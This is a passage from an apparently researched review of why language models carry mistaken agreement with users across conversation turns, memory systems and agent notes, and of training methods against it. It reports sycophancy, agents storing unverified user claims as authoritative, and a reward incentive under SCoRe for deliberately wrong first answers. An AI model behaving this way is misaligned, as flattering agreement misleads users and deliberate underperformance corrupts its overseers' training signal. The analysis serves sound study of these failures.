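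On five of the piece-by-piece tasks, GPT-4o's average score rose from 51.4 to 75.6 with these resets, close to the 79.2 it achieved with all the requirements in one list. However, the resets may not explain the whole gain. GPT-4o triggered one only about every 51 pieces, and an average task has about six pieces, so at most around 12% of the conversations would have included a reset. Even if every reset had turned a complete failure into a success, the score would have risen by only 12 points, half the reported gain. Resets could have been far more frequent on some tasks than this average suggests. But Khalid and colleagues took the scores without resets from the earlier study instead of running those conversations again, so other differences between the two simulations may also account for some of the gain.

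Their comparison of reset timings is more reliable, because they ran all the versions themselves. With Llama 3.1 8B, resets triggered by uncertainty worked better than random or regularly spaced ones. On the task of writing commands to other software, the uncertainty-triggered method used fewer resets and raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for random resets and 8.5 for regular ones. Each task had only 50 questions, though.

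An agreement error might never trigger this kind of reset, because a model can write "yes, that breaks even" with great confidence, and if the user is satisfied, later turns may not make it less certain. If a reset did occur, the model would build the new prompt from the user's messages, including the false claim. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that discarding the assistant's replies can also lose important information, such as reasoning that later turns rely on.

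### Real conversations with less history

Real users change the subject, ask unrelated questions and comment on earlier answers. Huang and colleagues therefore tested resets on 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges each. Four models answered every user message after the first, given different amounts of the history. GPT-5 then compared each answer with the one the same model gave with the full history, judging its quality and whether it stayed on topic.

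| What the model received | Models that did about as well as with the full history: quality | Models that did about as well as with the full history: staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Last exchange and the latest message | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Latest message only | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

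"About as well" includes small losses. Summaries were the most successful method and often did better than the full history. Summaries and the last-exchange method typically used about an eighth as much context as the full history.

The models needed so little partly because 36.4% of the later messages were new requests that made sense without the rest of the conversation. Keeping long earlier replies could also make answers worse. In one conversation, a user asked for a function to divide up a table of texts, and later for a different function that would work on a single text. Given the full history, the model mostly rebuilt the first function, but when a one-sentence summary replaced that code, it wrote what the user had asked for.

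These comparisons don't quite answer the question in the paper's title, *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, because the old replies came from whichever chatbot the user had originally talked to. A further experiment gave each model its own replies. The small DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B did better without them, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave better answers with them. GPT-5's preference for one answer over another also doesn't show which is true, since it might well choose a clear, helpful reply that builds on a false premise.

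Huang and colleagues ran a more objective test with maths problems. They took 103 of the piece-by-piece school problems, removed the assistant's replies and kept the user's messages unchanged. Accuracy partly recovered, which suggests that the models' own premature answers had caused some of the errors. This test is close to the control missing from the experiment with restated requirements. In one case, a model invented a detail early on and carried it through several turns to a wrong answer. In another, faulty reasoning persisted until the model declared the problem impossible. Because accuracy recovered only partly, receiving the information in pieces probably also causes some difficulty.

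### How common is context pollution?

Huang and colleagues use the term *context pollution* for errors, assumptions or style that carry over from earlier replies into later ones where they don't belong. To estimate how common it is, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 150 conversations containing 729 replies by GPT-5.2. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%), with at least one in 39.3% of the conversations. The most common problem was that GPT-5.2 kept following an earlier assumption or task after the user had asked for something else, followed by reusing faulty code and repeating false facts.

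A judge that reads a single transcript can detect a repeated mistake, but it can't determine whether the first occurrence caused the second. A model that is wrong about a novel will probably make the same mistake in two separate conversations. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.2 credited an economics paper to the wrong authors, supposedly because an earlier reply had drawn on those authors' work, but it might have just associated them with the topic. The 14.3% therefore estimates how often harmful repetition occurs, and self-conditioning may cause only some of it.

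The researchers then tested whether the length of the earlier text alone caused the flagged replies. For the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, they replaced every earlier assistant reply with irrelevant text of the same length, either Wikipedia passages or random Python code. GPT-5.2 answered again, and the judge flagged none of the 96 new replies.

Huang and colleagues do not report having GPT-5.2 answer the same messages again with the original history. They had selected these replies because the judge had flagged them, and sampling is random, so some of the mistakes would have disappeared on a second attempt anyway. That can't account for the whole fall from 96 to zero. Even if these messages were no more prone to pollution than average, each would have a 14.3% chance of another flagged reply, so we would expect about 14. The chance of getting none would be 0.857⁹⁶,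 or less than one in a million.

The judge's instructions could also explain this result. The judge was told to check whether the model's earlier replies had harmed the new one, for example through a repeated error or a false fact introduced earlier. If the judge read the new reply alongside the irrelevant text, it would have found no earlier error there, and so had no reason to call a mistake carry-over even if GPT-5.2 was repeating it. The paper does not specify which version of the history the judge saw.

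The irrelevant text may also have affected the model's behaviour directly. One GPT-5.2 reply contained an apology for earlier replies that had been "unrelated garbage text". A model that detects such obvious corruption might ignore its earlier replies and concentrate on the user's messages, but an ordinary mistaken reply would give it no reason to do so.

A better test would measure how often the mistake appears, without trying to identify its source. In the UMAP example, a program could check whether the new code contains the unsuitable distance setting. The experimenter would generate many replies with the original history, with irrelevant text and with a corrected history, and compare how often the setting appears in each case. For an agreement error, the experimenter would instead count how often the model answers $100,000.

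Huang and colleagues also trained a filter to decide, at each turn, whether to keep the assistant's old replies. It estimates the probability that the judge would prefer the answer written with the full history, then subtracts a penalty for the length of the old replies. With GPT-5.2, the filter achieved over 99% of the performance of always using the full history, with 87% of the tokens.

The estimate behind the filter is weak, however, with an F1 score of 0.61. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect predictor scores 1. The filter was also trained on the judge's overall preferences, so it has no specific way to detect mistaken agreement. It keeps or drops all the old replies together, whether they are right or wrong.

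### Deleting a correct answer

Dropping every reply is a problem when the assistant was right. If it had told the user that the investment loses 1% per cycle, deleting that reply would leave the user's false claim in the input with nothing to contradict it. The effect can be large. On the city questions, Gemma was far more likely to give in to an adviser when it couldn't see its own first answer.

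The balance depends on how often the assistant agrees in the first place. The invented figures for the investment experiment had the model answering $100,000 in 45% of conversations after its own "yes" and 30% after an irrelevant reply. Suppose the rate is 10% after a correct refusal, and that deleting the reply has the same effect as making it irrelevant. If the assistant wrongly agrees with a share *q* of the users who make the claim, the error rate with the replies kept is

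0.45*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*),

compared with 0.30 if the system deletes them. The two are equal when *q* = 0.20/0.35, or about 57%. Below that, deletion does more harm than good. An assistant that wrongly agrees 20% of the time would have an error rate of 17% with its replies and 30% without them.

Deletion therefore makes most sense for very agreeable models. If a system could tell which agreements were mistaken, correcting them would be better than deleting them, because a correction also answers the user's claim.

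### How a summary can turn a belief into a fact

Summaries avoid some of these losses, and long conversations often need them anyway. Coding assistants such as Claude Code summarise the early turns when a conversation gets too long for the context window, which is called compaction. But a summary of the investment conversation might change "the user believes the investment breaks even" to "the investment breaks even". The model would then have no record that the statement came from a user who hadn't checked it.

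*Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) explains why this kind of change is likely. Developers tune memory systems to keep memories short and retrieve answers well, which rewards dropping words that don't carry the answer, such as hedges and attributions. In an earlier collection of stored memories that the paper cites, 55% of those based on hearsay in conversation no longer showed that the claim was uncertain or second-hand, compared with 7% of those based on business emails.

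Ordinary accuracy checks can miss the change because they mostly look for statements that the source never contained, as *FACTWASH* (2026) points out. A check that compared the summary with the investment conversation would find the claim there, since both the user and the assistant had said the investment breaks even.

Attributing a stored claim to the user may not stop a model from relying on it. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested how much an agent relied on a stored claim when the wording varied. Adding "a user states" made no difference, but adding "a user thinks" stopped the agent from relying on the claim at all. The agent apparently responded to how confident the sentence sounded, regardless of who had said it. If other models behave the same way, storing "the user stated that the investment breaks even" would be little better than storing the bare claim.

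A summary can also keep a conclusion while losing the figures behind it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) observed this in a widely used summarising tool, and found that such a memory can be worse than an empty one. If a summary records that the investment breaks even but omits the percentages, the model can no longer do the calculation, and the only answer that fits the record is $100,000. With an empty memory, it would have to ask for the percentages. A model may also restate something wrongly. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* gives an anecdote in which a user planned to unify some code, and the model later described this as a decision not to unify it.

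### When a memory outlasts the conversation

Memory products carry information from one conversation to the next by extracting short statements about the user and inserting them into later prompts. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes models more sycophantic. They generated conversations in which a simulated user held a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals, then asked a multiple-choice question for which that belief suggested a wrong answer. The model received either the whole conversation or the memories that one of three commercial products had extracted from it. The table shows how often models switched to the user's answer on moral questions they had answered correctly without any context.

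| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The differences were much smaller on the science and medical questions. Those figures are also hard to interpret, because the reported rate of switching from the right answer to the user's is sometimes higher than the overall rate of abandoning the right answer, which should be impossible.

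On the moral questions, some of the increase came from presenting text as memories. When the researchers put the original conversation into the prompt normally used for memories, sycophancy was 21.4%, compared with 12.6% in a minimal prompt. A model that receives a list of facts about a user may treat the list as a cue to answer as that user would. But the extracted memories also raised sycophancy, whichever prompt the researchers used.

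Bensal and colleagues also varied how the assistant in the conversation responded to the mistaken belief. When GPT-5.2 saw the full conversation, it switched to the user's answer on 15.5% of the moral questions if the assistant had been supportive, 6.1% if it had been an ordinary helpful assistant, and 5.3% if it had been critical. This comes closer to the missing experiment on agreement than any of the studies that planted a wrong answer, and it suggests that earlier agreement can make later agreement more likely. It doesn't isolate the effect of earlier agreement, because the simulated user reacted to each reply and may have expressed the belief more strongly after receiving support. Other model instances also wrote the assistant's side of the conversation.

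With Mem0, the rate was almost the same after the assistant's support (43.7%) as after its criticism (42.1%). Mem0 extracts memories mainly from the user's messages, so it kept the mistaken belief but lost the assistant's objections.

The researchers then tried several changes to Mem0. A warning that memories might be opinions or misconceptions reduced GPT-5.2's sycophancy on the moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%. Including the assistant's side of the conversation reduced it to 20.3%, although they labelled the assistant's messages as the user's, which loses track of who said what. Replacing the memories with a prose summary that kept the speakers distinct worked best, reducing sycophancy to 12.8%. The summary was about as short as the memories, so the extra benefit probably came from the information it kept. Sycophancy was still twice as high as when the model was shown the full conversation.

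Some agents decide what to remember. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. A user made a questionable claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then erased the conversation but kept any notes the agent had written, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat. In one test, the user insisted that throwing things away was never the right way to deal with a cluttered room, and the agent saved this as a preference. When the user asked in the new chat for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent recommended cataloguing and keeping everything.

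By the study's main measure, answers in the new chat relied on the user's claim 68.1% of the time if the agent had saved it and 35.6% if it had not, so even without any memory, many answers would have favoured the claim. Agents also tend to save some claims more than others, but the gap was still 28.4 percentage points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, and in 25.0% it left out where the claim came from.

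The agent's first response strongly predicted whether it failed later. The later failure rate was 21.6% when the agent had challenged the claim and 69.5% when it had agreed to remember or apply it. Early agreement may therefore lead to later agreement even when the model never sees its earlier reply, because agreeing makes it more likely to write the note. Some of this difference must come from the claims themselves, since a model will more readily accept, save and reuse a claim it finds plausible.

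Newer models failed much less often. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest models in four families, the rate was still 40.8% when the agent had saved the claim, compared with 16.8% when it had not.

Retracting a claim is less effective once an agent has saved it in a note. In tests with MiniMax-M3 in Hermes-Agent, the failure rate on questions in the same domain fell only from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user retracted the claim in conversation, and to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note. But in the Mem0 experiment, sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user accepted the assistant's correction. Timing may explain the difference, because Mem0 extracted its memories from a conversation that already included the retraction, whereas the agent wrote its note before the user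 changed their mind.

Telling MiniMax-M3 to treat every note as unverified worked better still, with a failure rate of 27.8%. That instruction applies to true notes as well as false ones, and the similar warning added to Mem0 reduced its accuracy on a factual recall test from 73.6% to 72.6%.

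## Training models to recover from earlier mistakes

Deleting or summarising a conversation can remove correct answers along with mistakes. Another remedy is to leave the conversation as it is and train the model to recover from its mistakes. The usual approach is to let the model make its own mistakes during training and then teach it the right continuation. A training example that contains a mistake followed by a recovery is called a *corrected trajectory*. In the investment example, it would contain the user's claim, the assistant's "yes, that breaks even" and the question about six cycles, followed by a reply that gives $94,148 and withdraws the "yes".

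### An expert who labels the learner's mistakes

DAgger, the training method by Ross and colleagues, shows the idea most clearly. For a driving game, it works like this:

1. An expert drives, and the program records each situation and how the expert steered.
2. A learner trains on these recordings.
3. The learner drives, and may drift to the edge of the track, where the expert never went.
4. The expert looks at the situations the learner reached and says how to steer in each one.
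5. The program adds these labels to all the earlier recordings and trains a new learner on the whole collection.
6. After repeating steps 3 to 5 many times, the program keeps the learner that does best in validation.

The expert can also take control some of the time in early rounds, so that a poor first learner doesn't fill the training data with situations a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that leaving this out often worked best. The expert can also be a program, such as the near-optimal planner they used for Super Mario Bros.

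For a learner that only copies recordings, the extra cost can be as high as εT². DAgger instead lowers the error rate ε in situations that the learner gets into, and the extra cost then grows linearly with T. The argument for this has the expert take over for the last step of a run, then for the last two steps, and so on until the expert makes every step. Each change hands one more step to the expert, and it matters only if the learner would have chosen differently there, which has an average probability of ε. When the choices differ, the change in cost is at most u, the most that one mistake can add if an expert takes over afterwards. Over T steps, this adds up to at most uεT. With an error rate of 1%, 100 steps and u = 3, the extra cost is at most 3. The εT² bound gives 100, which is uninformative because the total cost of 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway.

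This guarantee requires an expert who can label any situation the learner reaches, and a learner that can match those labels. Mistakes must also be recoverable, because if one mistake ruins everything after it, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before. The number of training rounds needed also grows roughly in proportion to uT.

For a chatbot, the expert would read a conversation in which the assistant has already agreed with the false claim and write the next reply. The cost u is small if one sentence of correction repairs the damage, but much larger if the user has already sent the note to clients.

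In on-policy distillation, the expert is another language model. A student model writes its own replies, a teacher model scores each token, and the student is trained to match the teacher on those replies. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) argues that on tasks with many turns, the teacher's scores should count more at some turns than at others. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) found that the teacher assigned steadily lower probability to the student's text as a task went on, and that longer training did not help. Its method has the teacher write some turns early in training and then phases this out, much like DAgger's optional help from the expert.

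A teacher model could also be poor at correcting agreement errors in particular. If it tends to stay consistent with the conversation so far, as Anthropic believes its own models do, it may favour student responses that keep agreeing.

### When the target no longer fits

Showing a model its own mistakes helps only if it learns to produce the right continuation from them. Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed to fix exposure bias, doesn't ensure this. For each word in a training sentence, the network sees either the real previous word or one that it generated, chosen at random. Either way, it has to predict the real next word. Nearly all the words it sees are real at first, and the share of generated ones grows during training.

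The method raised an image-captioning network's score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6, and Bengio and colleagues won a captioning competition with it in 2015. A network that always saw its own words during training scored 11.2. A network trained with random words in place of its own scored 29.2, so part of the improvement may have come from general robustness to noise.

In *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) objected that the method rewards the wrong predictions. Suppose the training text consists of "New York" and "Los Angeles" in equal numbers. If the real text is "New York" and the program replaces "New" with "Los", the network is still trained to predict "York", even though it now follows "Los". When the program replaces half of the first words with the network's own guesses, a network that fits the data perfectly will predict "York" after "Los"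 25% of the time. When it replaces all of them, the first word is unrelated to the second, so the network should predict "York" and "Angeles" equally often after either first word.

Huszár showed that the method pushes a network towards ignoring the preceding words, even with unlimited data. He accepted that such a network might recover better from mistakes, and speculated that the captions were good because training had stopped before the network learned to do this. DAgger doesn't have this problem, because the expert gives a new answer for each situation the learner reaches.

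The same problem could arise in conversations. Suppose a developer replaces a correct reply with "yes, that breaks even" but keeps the original next reply, which begins "As I said, it loses 1% per cycle". The assistant never said that in the altered conversation, so training on this conversation would teach the model to misreport its own earlier replies.

### Mistakes followed by corrections

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) added mistakes and their corrections to a model's pretraining data. They suspected that models rarely correct themselves in the middle of an answer because people who notice a mistake while writing usually delete it.

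A program generated school-style maths problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of backpacks in different rooms. The typical mistake on these problems is to start calculating a quantity before the ones it depends on are known. At each step of the training solutions, the program had a fixed chance of inserting this mistake, followed by a marker for going back and then the correct step.

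The models were trained on problems that needed up to 15 operations. On problems that needed 23, models trained on error-free solutions were right about 78% of the time. Accuracy rose to about 94% for models trained on solutions with a 50% chance of a mistake at each step, even though they saw fewer problems in the same amount of training text.

The models did not generally learn to make more mistakes. With a 20% chance of a mistake in training, they went back less than 0.3 times per problem on average. The correct step was still the most likely one at each point, so a model that favours likely tokens would usually choose it. With a 50% chance, they went back two to four times per problem, but did so less often when the researchers excluded the mistakes from the training target, and accuracy stayed about the same. A record full of mistakes did cause more mistakes in the running-sum task,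 where nobody had corrected the earlier totals.

Correcting mistakes was much harder than detecting them. Even when a model had learned only from error-free solutions, a classifier reading its internal activity could often tell when it had just started on the wrong quantity. But when the researchers used the classifier to make the model go back and try again, accuracy on the hardest problems in one set rose only from 78% to 80%. Training a finished model on corrections by adjusting a small number of added weights, a popular way to save money, did not teach it to correct itself. Updating all of its weights did, but took about as much training as including the corrections from the start.

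These mistakes were simpler than agreement errors because the correction always came immediately and no user believed the mistake. An assistant may have to correct a mistaken agreement ten turns later, when the user has already relied on it.

### Rewarding a better second answer

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied a model's own mistakes in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Gemini 1.5 Flash attempted a maths problem, and the researchers then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error. They sent the same message whether the solution was right or wrong. Without special training, the model's second answers were worse than its first.

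The researchers first tried supervised training, in which the model imitates examples of good corrections. Some examples were the model's own successful corrections, and others paired a wrong answer with a right one. They also tried adding examples in which the first answer was right and the second kept it. SCoRe, their own method, uses reinforcement learning instead.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
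|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections and right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones, and right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

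Supervised training fell short partly because the examples contained the original model's mistakes. As training changed the model, it got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its new ones. Models also learned to change their answers very little. When the training examples paired first and second answers and included cases where a right answer was kept, the model's second answer was never better or worse than its first.

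Ordinary reinforcement learning also produced models that rarely changed their answers. A model can earn the full reward by correcting a wrong answer, or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. The second strategy works just as well on problems the model has practised, but it doesn't help when the model gets a new problem wrong.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the model's first answers close to those it gave before training. This makes the model practise changing answers that are still often wrong. In the second stage, both answers earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the second earns a bonus of

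α × (reward for the second answer − reward for the first answer).

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which re-implemented SCoRe for comparison with a newer method, set α to 10. A model that corrects a wrong answer earns 0 + 1 + 10 = 11, while one that changes a right answer to a wrong one earns 1 + 0 − 10 = −9. Two right answers earn only 2, so in principle a model could learn to get its first answer wrong on purpose. That evidently didn't happen in the original study, where first answers improved from 52.6% to 60.0%. But a developer who rewarded a chatbot for withdrawing mistaken agreements would need to watch for the same incentive.

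On the maths problems, SCoRe helped mostly by teaching the model to leave right answers alone. Training improved the change in accuracy between the first and second answers by 15.6 points, of which 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. Even after training, the model fixed only 14.5% of its wrong answers. Results were more encouraging in programming, where a different Gemini model fixed its first program in 15.2% of all problems, up from 7.9%, and spoiled slightly fewer working programs.

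SCoRe's training also needs a way to check answers, and the model always received a message suggesting that it look for a mistake. An ordinary conversation may not provide either. A user who believes that the investment breaks even, for example, won't prompt the model to check for an error.

### Training with planted wrong answers

Nam and colleagues, in *Pigeonholing*, tested training for cases where nobody points out the mistake. They inserted wrong answers into multiple-choice questions and trained three small models to answer correctly anyway. One version used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that here rewards right answers. The other used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions without the inserted answers.

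One set of models was trained on 3,370 school science questions and also tested on professional and graduate-level subjects. Another set was trained on 2,660 questions about what people think and feel, and also tested on social situations and motives. During testing, the conversation contained either three wrong answers from the assistant or one wrong answer from the user.

| Wrong answers in the test | Relative gain over ordinary PPO | Relative gain over ordinary DPO |
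|---|---|---|
| From the assistant | 43% | 34% |
| From the user | 60% | 35% |

(These are the published averages. Dividing the average scores gives the same figures for the user's mistakes, but only about 38% and 26% for the assistant's.)

The results behind these averages vary widely by model and test. When the assistant had already made three mistakes in the conversation, Gemma 2 2B scored 33.8% on graduate-level science after PPO with planted mistakes, compared with 4.0% after ordinary PPO. In the same comparison, Qwen3 4B's score rose only from 16.2% to 17.7%. Before any of this training, it had scored 40.9% when the conversation contained no mistakes. Qwen3 gained nothing on average across the three science and academic tests, but it improved by 18 to 21 points on the social ones.

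The largest gain, 77 points, is measured against ordinary PPO, which made the model much worse. Qwen2.5 3B originally answered 71.6% of school science questions correctly after a user's mistake. Ordinary PPO reduced this to 14.4%, while PPO with planted mistakes raised it to 91.5%, about 20 points above the original.

Gemma's improvement is also suspicious. After training with planted mistakes, it got only 14.1% of the graduate-level questions right on its first attempt when the conversation contained no mistakes, and did much better when it could see a wrong answer. The planted answers were always wrong, so Gemma may have learned to avoid any option already in the conversation, a habit that would also make a chatbot abandon its correct answers. Ruling out one of four options and guessing among the rest would give 33.3%, almost exactly Gemma's score with a wrong answer visible. The other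 two models did not show this pattern.

The researchers also had the models answer each question three times in a row, with their own earlier answers visible and no feedback. The table compares this with the test that used three planted mistakes.

| Test and model | Planted mistakes: ordinary PPO | Planted mistakes: PPO trained on mistakes | Own answers: ordinary PPO | Own answers: PPO trained on mistakes |
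|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science: Qwen2.5 3B | 19.2% | 22.2% | 40.9% | 41.9% |
| Graduate-level science: Gemma 2 2B | 4.0% | 33.8% | 26.8% | 34.9% |
| Graduate-level science: Qwen3 4B | 16.2% | 17.7% | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Social situations: Qwen2.5 3B | 55.8% | 62.2% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| Social situations: Gemma 2 2B | 45.5% | 61.8% | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| Social situations: Qwen3 4B | 54.4% | 62.5% | 74.0% | 75.9% |

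On the social questions, training on planted mistakes raised scores by 6 to 16 points when the mistakes were planted, but by at most 2 points when the models saw their own answers. Gemma's gain on the science questions is the only large one that carried over to a model's own answers. In these tests, no model's score fell from one attempt to the next, perhaps because a question counted as solved once any attempt was right. If so, the scores would not show whether the training made models abandon right answers.

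### Why planted mistakes and real ones need different skills

Suppose a model can answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly in a fresh conversation. If an experimenter plants a wrong answer to every question, the model can still get 70 right by ignoring those answers. Now suppose the model answers all 100 questions itself, and the experimenter asks again about the 30 it got wrong. If it ignores its earlier answers, it is in the same position as the first time, and it will repeat all 30 mistakes if it always picks the most probable token. To do better, it has to find the flaw in its work or try a different method.

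Nam and colleagues explain their results similarly. Their training preserves a model's existing ability when misleading text is present, but doesn't make the model better at solving the problem. Like Silver and colleagues, they suspect that a model's own mistakes are harder to recover from than planted ones.

The programming results from Kumar and colleagues show the same gap. Training on pairs of wrong and right programs raised a model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the pair-trained model revised its own programs, its success rate fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while SCoRe's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

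Agreement errors are the model's own mistakes, but like planted errors, they are ones the model has the ability to avoid, since by definition it would reject the claim if asked neutrally. If training could stop the user's claim and the earlier "yes" from influencing the answer, the model should get the investment question right. This makes agreement errors a more promising target for training than gaps in a model's knowledge. They may still be harder to resist than randomly planted answers, because the user continues to believe the claim and it was persuasive enough for the model to accept once.

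### Training against sycophancy

Petrov and colleagues tried supervised training on false theorems. They took about 15,000 maths problems and altered half of them to ask for a proof of something false. Qwen3-4B wrote more than 30,000 replies, and the researchers kept the 13,000 that exposed and repaired a false statement or attempted a valid problem. They drew the final training set from these, with 90% about false statements and 10% about valid problems to keep the model from learning to reject everything.

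The model's sycophancy rate fell from 55.5% to 50.9%, and the share of original problems it solved rose from 33.6% to 37.9%. Each figure has a margin of error of more than 4 points, so the true improvements could be very small. Instructing the untrained model to check the statement first worked better, reducing sycophancy to 43.7%. Combining a warning about false statements with repeated checking reduced it to 32.1%.

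The weak result does not show that training on corrected trajectories would fail, because the examples contained no earlier agreement for the model to recover from. Selecting a model's own best replies and training on them also resembles one of the supervised methods that did poorly in the SCoRe study.

Consistency training needs no answer key. The developer asks a question neutrally, records the model's reply y, and then trains the model to give the same reply to a version x′ of the prompt that contains a misleading cue. Training minimises

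−log P(y | x′),

which is smallest when the model is certain to give its neutral reply despite the cue. A variant matches the model's internal activity in the two cases instead of its words. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared the two, and according to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), they reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. The latter also cites evidence that consistency training can make existing misalignment worse.

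The method suits agreement errors well, since they are already defined by comparing a reply with the model's neutral one. For the investment example, the neutral prompt would give the percentages and ask about six cycles. The other prompt would add the user's claim and the assistant's "yes". *MAIGO* (2026) proposes a related method, history-cleaned on-policy self-distillation, for models that get lost in conversation. In self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher, and the teacher usually gets better input than the student. A teacher that reads a cleaned history would have no earlier agreement to stay consistent with.

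Consistency training assumes the added text is irrelevant, but sometimes that text gives the model a good reason to change its answer. If the user explains that the 10% gain is a share of the original stake, training the model to match its neutral reply would teach it to ignore the explanation. Researchers found the same trade-off between resisting users and accepting corrections when they used system prompts or removed weights. If the neutral reply is wrong, the training also reinforces the error.

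Other researchers use reinforcement learning. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) rewards reasoning steps that reduce the model's uncertainty. Among other problems, it addresses models retracting correct answers when the user says they are wrong. This is worth preventing, but training only on such cases could also make a model defend its mistaken agreements. For questions with no answer key, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method designed to reward honest answers that nobody can check.

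### What a training set for agreement errors needs

The training set needs earlier agreements that were right as well as ones that were wrong. If all of them were wrong, the model would learn to withdraw whatever it said before. The set also needs user objections that deserve different responses. The investment example gives five basic cases.

| Earlier in the conversation | User's next message | Reply to train towards |
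|---|---|---|
| The user says the investment breaks even, and the assistant agrees | Asks about $100,000 after six cycles | About $94,148, and the earlier agreement was wrong |
| The user says it loses 1% per cycle, and the assistant agrees | Asks about $100,000 after six cycles | About $94,148, with no retraction |
| The user says it breaks even, and the assistant agrees | Points out that it really loses 1% per cycle | Accepts the correction |
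| The user says it loses 1% per cycle, and the assistant agrees | Insists, without a reason, that it breaks even | Keeps the original answer |
| The user says it loses 1% per cycle, and the assistant agrees | Explains that the gain is 10% of the original stake | Accepts that it breaks even |

To get all five cases right, a model has to consider the investment itself, because no simple habit works in all of them. A model that always stands by its earlier reply fails the first, third and fifth cases, and one that always abandons it fails the second and fourth. Always adopting the user's latest view fails the first and fourth.

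A reward based only on the final number would not teach the model to withdraw its earlier agreement, which the first case requires. The reward should also depend on the model's first response to the claim. Otherwise, the model could be rewarded for agreeing wrongly and then correcting itself.

Training on all five kinds of example can still fail if the method or the proportions are wrong. In the SCoRe study, adding right answers to the paired examples taught the model to stop correcting anything. Developers would have to measure performance on each case separately, using new claims, because the average could improve simply because the model became more stubborn.

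The mistaken agreements should come from the model being trained. A developer could sample many replies to each false claim, keep those in which the model agrees, and repeat this as training changes the model. Such replies will become rare as the model improves, so the developer could then reuse older ones, much as Kumar and colleagues sometimes added first attempts from the original model during later training. The number of turns before the correction should vary, because a model that has only practised withdrawing an agreement immediately may not do so after a long discussion of the note's layout.
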